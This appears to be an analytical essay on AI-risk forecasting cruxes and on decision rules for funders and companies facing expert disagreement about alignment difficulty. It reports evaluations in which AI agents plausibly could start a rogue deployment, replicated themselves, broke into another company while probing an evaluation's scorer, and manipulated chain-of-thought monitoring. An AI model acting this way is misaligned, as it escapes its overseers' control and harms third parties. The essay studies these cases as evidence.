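| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Open, and hard to judge because the wording gives no starting figures |
| Superforecasters' views on extinction and on lethal technologies | Depend on surveys in 2030 |

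The closest match to the ARC Evals crux comes from METR, which used to be called ARC Evals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge.

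That is alarming, but it doesn't satisfy the crux. The answer is yes only if evaluators conclude that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively and evade deactivation "in the wild". "Plausibly" is weaker than that conclusion, and starting a minimal deployment inside a company is easier than surviving outside one while people try to shut the model down.

Evidence on replication alone is stronger. The website Live in the Future describes a May 2026 test by the research group Palisade in which an Anthropic model replicated itself in 81% of attempts. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, let their commands run without human review and given them target machines with known weaknesses. The test is good evidence for the first ability under easy conditions. It may also be evidence for part of the second, since the copies took over computing power, but it provides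 little evidence about the third.

A skeptic in the 2023 project anticipated this sort of ambiguity, objecting that models might have the three abilities "only barely", that they could have them without hurting anyone, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the two sides may picture different events when they read the same question, with a concerned person imagining a model that resists a powerful government and a skeptic imagining one that only technically meets the criteria.

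The crux about disabling a power-seeking system is closer to a yes. Its wording counts hacking that a system does on its own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company moved to contain them once it realised what had happened. A frontier model easily passes the question's $10 million cost threshold. But stopping a group of agents leaves the underlying model intact, so a strict judge could say OpenAI never tried to disable the system. It's also debatable whether the agents acted on their own initiative, because they were in a hacking test, even though Hugging Face wasn't a legitimate target.

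The "AI writes AI" crux is easier to judge. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung*, a German radio report on a METR study of Anthropic, says that AI isn't yet working fully autonomously there, though METR warns that it may soon. The crux also requires the AI to act unasked and deploy the result without permission, so heavy use of AI in research that people direct doesn't meet it.

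### How each camp can read the same evidence

METR's word "motive" is more relevant to alignment difficulty than anything in the ARC Evals wording. If present methods were nearly enough, agents that a company trusts with internal work should have no plausible motive for a rogue deployment. A pessimist can therefore count the finding as evidence that those methods leave gaps in systems people can still supervise. An optimist can reply that METR found the problem before it did great harm, and that Leike's argument requires only that faults be steadily corrected, not that today's models be flawless.

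The Hugging Face incident similarly divides people. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An optimist sees agents that took a test too literally in a badly isolated test environment, while a pessimist sees instrumental convergence in practice, because agents with a dull goal broke into another company to pursue it. The pessimist's reading seems stronger to the extent that nobody told the agents to cooperate. But the failure occurred at a level of capability where people could still discover it and respond, which is where optimists expect failures to be useful.

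METR president Chris Painter told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The skeptics of 2023 wanted the same thing, since they trusted demonstrations more than arguments. The incident demonstrates dangerous behaviour in a real system, but a skeptic whose low estimate rests on the difficulty of killing everyone could accept every fact about it and barely change that estimate.

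Evidence on automated research is harder to interpret. METR's study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps building better AI) less than a year away.

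The reactions he describes illustrate the value of information. METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so they had a lot to learn. Mowshowitz had already expected something like it and changed his views only slightly.

Experts can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

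Faster AI progress shortens the time available for alignment research, but it doesn't show that alignment is harder. Suppose that alignment needs 15 more years at today's pace and that dangerous AI is 20 years away. If AI progress doubles in speed, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years, and alignment research has to go at least 1.5 times as fast to be ready. The optimists hope that the same AI assistants will speed up both. Hubinger worries that they will mainly speed up work whose results people can check, such as raising a benchmark score, and the results of the hardest alignment work can't be checked that way. The METR figures measure capabilities, so they don't show which of these is happening.

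### When a "no" stops being reassuring

The question of whether ARC Evals would find dangerous abilities in AI models was expected to narrow the gap mainly if the answer was no. A no can do that only if evaluators are able to find such abilities when they exist. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

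With reliable evaluators, an answer of no lowers Yael's estimate from 22.9% to 19.4%. If evaluators would miss the three abilities half the time, a no could mean either that the abilities are absent or that nobody found them. Her estimate would then fall only to 21.5%, less than half as far.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic did redact the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the study of automated research. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue. If the answer to a crux is to persuade both camps, evaluators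 must be able to publish it in full, even when it is unwelcome.

### Better questions about alignment difficulty

The 2023 cruxes were chosen for a dispute about catastrophe, so few of them would separate people who disagree about alignment. A better question would be about what models do when they have a chance to misbehave. For example: *By the end of 2029, will outside evaluators find that a widely used model passed its developer's alignment audits while pursuing a goal the developer had tried to remove?*

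Suppose the hypothetical optimist and pessimist, at 5% and 90%, answer like this:

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of yes | 10% | 70% | |
| Risk now | 5% | 90% | 85 points |
| Risk if yes | 20% | 93% | 73 points |
| Risk if no | 3.3% | 83% | 79.7 points |

This question would narrow the gap whether the answer was yes or no. The logarithmic pool of the two people's probabilities of a yes is 34%, and at that probability the gap should shrink by about 7.6 points, or 9%. The question does better than the ARC Evals question did for Blake and Yael because the two people are 60 points apart on the crux and both would move.

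To get honest forecasts, organisers should first write a few sample cases and have both sides say whether each would count as a yes. They should also name judges both sides accept. Experts chosen by the concerned team were to judge the "Alignment solution" question, which gave skeptics little reason to care about it.

The example depends on the pessimist expecting visible trouble by 2029. Someone at MIRI might instead expect models to pass their audits and behave well until they are superhuman, and so assign a yes the same 10% probability as the optimist does. Then neither could expect the answer to move the other's estimate on average, and their forecasts would differ only on questions about much more capable systems.

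## Making decisions while the experts remain divided

Governments, funders and AI companies have to act before the experts agree. If they rely on a single pooled probability, their decision can look simple but depend on which pooling formula someone used.

### When the choice of pool reverses a decision

An example from a forum discussion among forecasters offers a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that yields 500 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected value if *p* is above 2%. One expert puts *p* at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which gives the gamble an expected value of about 25 and makes it the better choice. The logarithmic pool is about 1%, which gives the gamble an expected value of about 5 and makes the sure gain better.

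If the lower expert said one in a billion instead, the linear pool would still be 5% and the gamble would still be worth 25. The logarithmic pool would fall to about one in 95,000, and at that probability the gamble would not be worth taking even if the prize were 500,000.

Expected-value reasoning calls for the linear pool here if the gamble's value is proportional to *p* and each expert has an even chance of being the one who is right. The gamble is worth 50 if the first expert is right and 0.5 if the second is, for an average of 25.25. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that the higher estimate deserves most of the attention in a decision. The gamble's value depends heavily on whether that estimate is 1% or 3%, but hardly at all on whether the lower one is 0.01% or 0.0000001%.

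The linear pool fails when the payoff isn't proportional to the probability. Suppose the same two figures are the yearly chance that an institution collapses, and what matters is how long it lasts. One expert expects it to last 10 years and the other expects 1,000, for an average of 505. The linear pool implies about 20 years and the logarithmic pool about 100. To get 505 from a single yearly probability, we would need 0.2%, the harmonic mean of the two estimates. In general, if the payoff is a function f of the probability, the single number *p*\* that gives the right answer satisfies

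f(*p*\*) = ½ f(*p*₁) + ½ f(*p*₂)

For the gamble, f is a straight line and *p*\* is the ordinary average. The logarithmic pool is right when the payoff is linear in log odds, but few real payoffs are. It is therefore safer to calculate the payoff under each expert's estimate and average the results. This also allows the weights on the experts to change with evidence. After ten years without a collapse, the weight on the more optimistic expert should rise from 50% to 74%, an update that a fixed yearly figure would not allow.

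Defenders of the logarithmic pool answer that a probability shouldn't depend on what someone wants to use it for. If the best estimate given both reports is 1%, they argue, every decision about that event should use 1%. They accept averaging probabilities when experts reason from incompatible assumptions and make no allowance for being wrong, but prefer averaging log odds when experts have already weighed each other's arguments.

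One well-founded estimate would serve every decision about an event, as the defenders say, but neither pool is guaranteed to be that estimate. The camps' accounts of AI risk are also largely incompatible. The 22 participants in the 2023 project heard each other's arguments for eight weeks, which somewhat favours the log-odds pool. But their forecasts barely moved, so they don't seem to have allowed much for the other side being right. The linear pool is the better guide to decisions whose value is proportional to the risk.

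Many decisions don't depend on how the estimates are pooled. With estimates of 0.12% and 20%, the two pools lead to different decisions only when the break-even risk lies between 1.70% and 10.06%. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, even the median skeptic, at 0.12%, should support it without any pooling.

### Planning for a difficulty nobody expects

Averaging the difficulty itself can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose the optimists think alignment needs 2 more years and the pessimists think it needs 40. Suppose also that dangerous AI will arrive in 5 years unless governments agree now on a delay of fixed length. Having alignment ready when the AI arrives is worth 100 points, and each year of delay subtracts 1 point.

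| Delay | If alignment needs 2 years | If it needs 40 years | If it needed 21 years | Average of the two real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 years | 80 | −20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 years | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A planner who averages 2 and 40 years gets 21 and chooses the 20-year delay. The geometric mean, 8.9 years, leads to the same choice. But that delay is longer than necessary if the optimists are right and too short if the pessimists are right, and it has the lowest expected value of the three options.

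A delay that ended as soon as researchers solved alignment would do better than any fixed delay. It would score 100 in the optimists' case and 65 in the pessimists', for an average of 82.5. MIRI's proposal to wait "for as long as necessary" is a plan of this kind. Such a plan requires people to recognise a solution, and the camps may not agree on what counts as one.

### Rules that keep the camps apart

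In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) argues that planners needn't settle on one theory when the evidence fits several. They can list every state of the world that a credible theory allows, work out how well each action would do in each state, and apply a decision rule to the full set of results.

Manski's main example outside economics is climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models and nobody can show which is best, so analysts usually merge the results into one projection. One reason they give is that the merged projection has fitted past climate better than the models do on average. Manski points out that this may follow from algebra alone. The squared error of an average forecast can't exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts, even if all the models are poor. He and two colleagues instead treated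 each model as possibly correct and looked for a policy that would not fall too far short under any of them.

The same approach works for research funding. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* argues that work that is necessary if alignment is easy can be harmful if it is hard, because an inadequate technique may hide misbehaviour while making systems more useful. The invented payoffs below reflect this. Each row shows what a funder gets by spending the whole budget on one project, and the percentages are the mixture's weights on the three cases.

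| Project | Easy (50%) | Intermediate (30%) | Hard (20%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refine present training methods | 40 | 20 | −30 | 20 |
| Develop oversight and interpretability | 20 | 60 | 20 | 32 |
| Prepare to halt AI development | −20 | 10 | 100 | 13 |

A funder who maximises expected value spends everything on oversight and interpretability.

Minimax regret ignores the percentages. The regret of a choice is the best payoff available in a case minus the payoff the choice actually gives, and the rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. For an action *c*, a state *s* and a payoff w, it solves

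min over *c* of max over *s* of [max over *d* of w(*d*, *s*) − w(*c*, *s*)]

where *d* runs over all the available actions. Oversight has a largest regret of 80, because in the hard case it earns 20 when preparing a halt would have earned 100. Refining present methods has a largest regret of 130. Preparing a halt has the smallest, at 60, so a funder who must choose one project prepares a halt.

Splitting the budget lowers the largest regret further. If a share *h* goes to preparing a halt and the rest to oversight, the regret is 20 + 40*h* in the easy case and 80 − 80*h* in the hard one. Both equal 40 when *h* is one half, and the regret in the intermediate case is then 25.

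Another kind of portfolio gives the best project for each case a share equal to that case's probability. Here that means 50% for present methods, 30% for oversight and 20% for a halt.

| Rule | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Expected value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value: all on oversight | 20 | 60 | 20 | 32 | 80 |
| Minimax regret, one project: all on a halt | −20 | 10 | 100 | 13 | 60 |
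| Minimax regret, split: half oversight, half halt | 0 | 35 | 60 | 22.5 | 40 |
| Portfolio matched to the cases | 22 | 30 | 11 | 22.2 | 89 |

The matched portfolio has the largest regret in the table, although it looks cautious, because half the money goes to work that backfires in the hard case. Splitting money among projects is a good hedge only if the projects don't undo one another.

Manski defends splitting as a way to balance two errors. A health planner who gives everyone the same treatment, whether A or B, risks a large loss if the other is better. Giving some patients A and others B guarantees that some get the worse treatment, but makes the possible loss smaller. His other cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst-case payoff. In the oversight example, maximin and expected value lead to the same choice, since oversight never earns less than 20.

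Minimax regret has a serious weakness as a guide to funding because it ignores probabilities. It would give the same even split if everyone agreed that the hard case had only a 0.1% chance. The rule makes most sense when nobody can defend any probabilities, but here the camps have at least some evidence for theirs.

Diminishing returns are another, simpler reason to split a budget. The table assumes that doubling the money doubles the payoff, but the first million spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. If returns diminish fast enough, maximising expected value also leads to a portfolio. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports Olah's advice to support any method beyond the present margin of safety research that would otherwise go undeveloped and would reduce the risk in some scenario. That is good advice if the work is harmless in the other scenarios,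 but riskier otherwise.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recommends a more one-sided caution. When researchers can't settle a basic question, they should adopt the assumptions that make them least likely to trust an alignment method that will fail. A funder who applied this to difficulty would plan for alignment being hard. But this accounts for only one of Manski's two errors and leaves out what is lost by stopping a technology that was safe to build.

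### How AI companies plan across scenarios

In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic divided the range of difficulty into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and described what it would do in each. In the optimistic scenario, where present techniques are largely sufficient, it might shift towards helping policymakers with other risks. In an intermediate scenario, it would find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In a pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could stop dangerous systems from being built.

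Anthropic called its plan for handling uncertainty about alignment difficulty a "portfolio approach". It aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expected safety research to make the most difference, and said people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence against it. Its statement of the plan gave no probabilities or budget shares for the scenarios, so outsiders can't check whether the company's spending fits the plan.

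OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) also plans for two futures, but they differ mainly in how fast AI develops. If AI turns out to be a "normal technology", OpenAI expects conventional policy to work and wants little additional regulation of systems roughly as capable as those of late 2025. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, it expects to need close coordination with several governments. It recommends some steps for both futures, such as building up an equivalent of the cybersecurity industry to make society more resilient to AI. A divided group can support such steps more easily because its members don't have to resolve their disagreement first.

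OpenAI also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. That statement doesn't specify how a company would decide that it had met this condition.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "embracing uncertainty" as a core principle and describes safety as a science. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that OpenAI treats uncertainty as permission to go ahead and learn along the way. MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that.

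Although a company can divide its budget, it must either build a superintelligence or wait, so a portfolio can't settle this dispute. Suppose building too early loses 100 points and waiting needlessly loses 5. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when a planner can't split a choice between two actions, the smallest achievable maximum regret is the lower of the two possible losses, which is 5 here. Minimizing maximum regret therefore means waiting, however small the chance of disaster.

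Waiting has the higher expected value only if the chance that building is a mistake exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. If we use the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% for that chance, the linear pool is 10.06%, which makes waiting the better choice, but the logarithmic pool is 1.70%, which makes building better. MIRI's argument rests on the chance being "decent", so it doesn't need minimax regret, and a skeptic who puts the chance at 0.12% could accept the reasoning and still want to build.

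### The case for researching difficulty itself

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic made it a top priority to find out which scenario is true. In the research table, a funder who knew this in advance would earn 40, 60 or 100, depending on the scenario. The expected value would be 58, compared with 32 for the best choice made without knowing, so a perfect test would be worth 26 points. If payoffs shrink in proportion to the budget left over, the funder could spend almost 45% of the budget on the test and still come out ahead.

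A less informative test might be worth nothing. If a test could identify the intermediate case but not tell easy from hard, the funder would choose oversight whatever the result, because oversight is best in the intermediate case and at least as good as any other option if the test rules that case out. A test that only separates the hard case from the other two would raise the expected value to 48. Most of the benefit therefore comes from identifying the hard case, which Anthropic warned may be impossible until very powerful systems exist.

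Recent evidence suggests that monitoring advanced models is getting harder. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes his concerns about machines smarter than people. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, is "progressively diminishing". Advanced models can manipulate this reasoning, and they sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki also expects a lack of confidence to increasingly hold back AI progress. If he is right, better tests of alignment would be useful even to a company that cared only about moving faster.

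The best argument for researching alignment difficulty is that showing a problem is hard may be much easier than solving it. Researchers could turn each camp's intuitions into predictions about systems still weaker than people, or deliberately try to produce deception and other proposed failures in small models. Clear evidence could also persuade rival companies and governments to stop together, which private conviction can't do. Pessimists who expect short timelines have a particular reason to favour this work, because they think there isn't time to solve alignment anyway. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI similarly expected empirical alignment work to inform a decision about whether the whole field should slow down.

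Researchers can gauge the difficulty of alignment by solving the easy problems first and seeing how quickly they advance, but only if the hard problems resemble the easy ones. Early progress is a poor guide if success depends on a single missing idea, or if the easy solutions rely on human supervision that won't work on superhuman systems. Experiments on small models may also mislead, because those models may lack the abilities that make alignment hard. A failure produced in a small model is therefore useful evidence for the pessimists, but a search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence for the optimists.

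### Whether keeping the camps apart hides the weights

Someone who refuses to put probabilities on the camps still has to choose, and the choice implies probabilities. For example, a funder who maximised expected value would choose the minimax-regret split between oversight and a halt only if both projects had the same expected value. That requires the hard case to have a probability between 33% and 38%, depending on how the rest is divided between the easy and intermediate cases. The mixture gave the hard case only 20%, so a funder who chooses the split is acting as if that case were much more likely.

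Similar results hold elsewhere. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proves that a rule minimising the largest average squared regret matches what a Bayesian would do if they started from the least favourable prior and split treatments according to their probability of being better. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how much information to give an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The designer in the paper divides weight between the worst case and the best case, and one can read those weights as the probabilities that the AI is misaligned or aligned.

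A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Manski answers that such probabilities are mathematical constructs that describe a pattern of choices and needn't express what anyone believes. That is a fair account of the planner's mind, but people who have to live with the policy can still ask whether the hard case is as likely as the split implies.

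The objection is strongest against plans that mention several scenarios without explaining how much weight each gets. It is weaker against a funder who starts with the decision and works out which probabilities would change it. If the easy and intermediate cases keep their 5-to-3 ratio, oversight has the highest expected value for any probability of the hard case up to 35%. Two funders who put that probability at 5% and 30% should therefore both back oversight. A third who puts it at 60% should prepare for a halt, and can debate with the other two whether the probability is above 35%.
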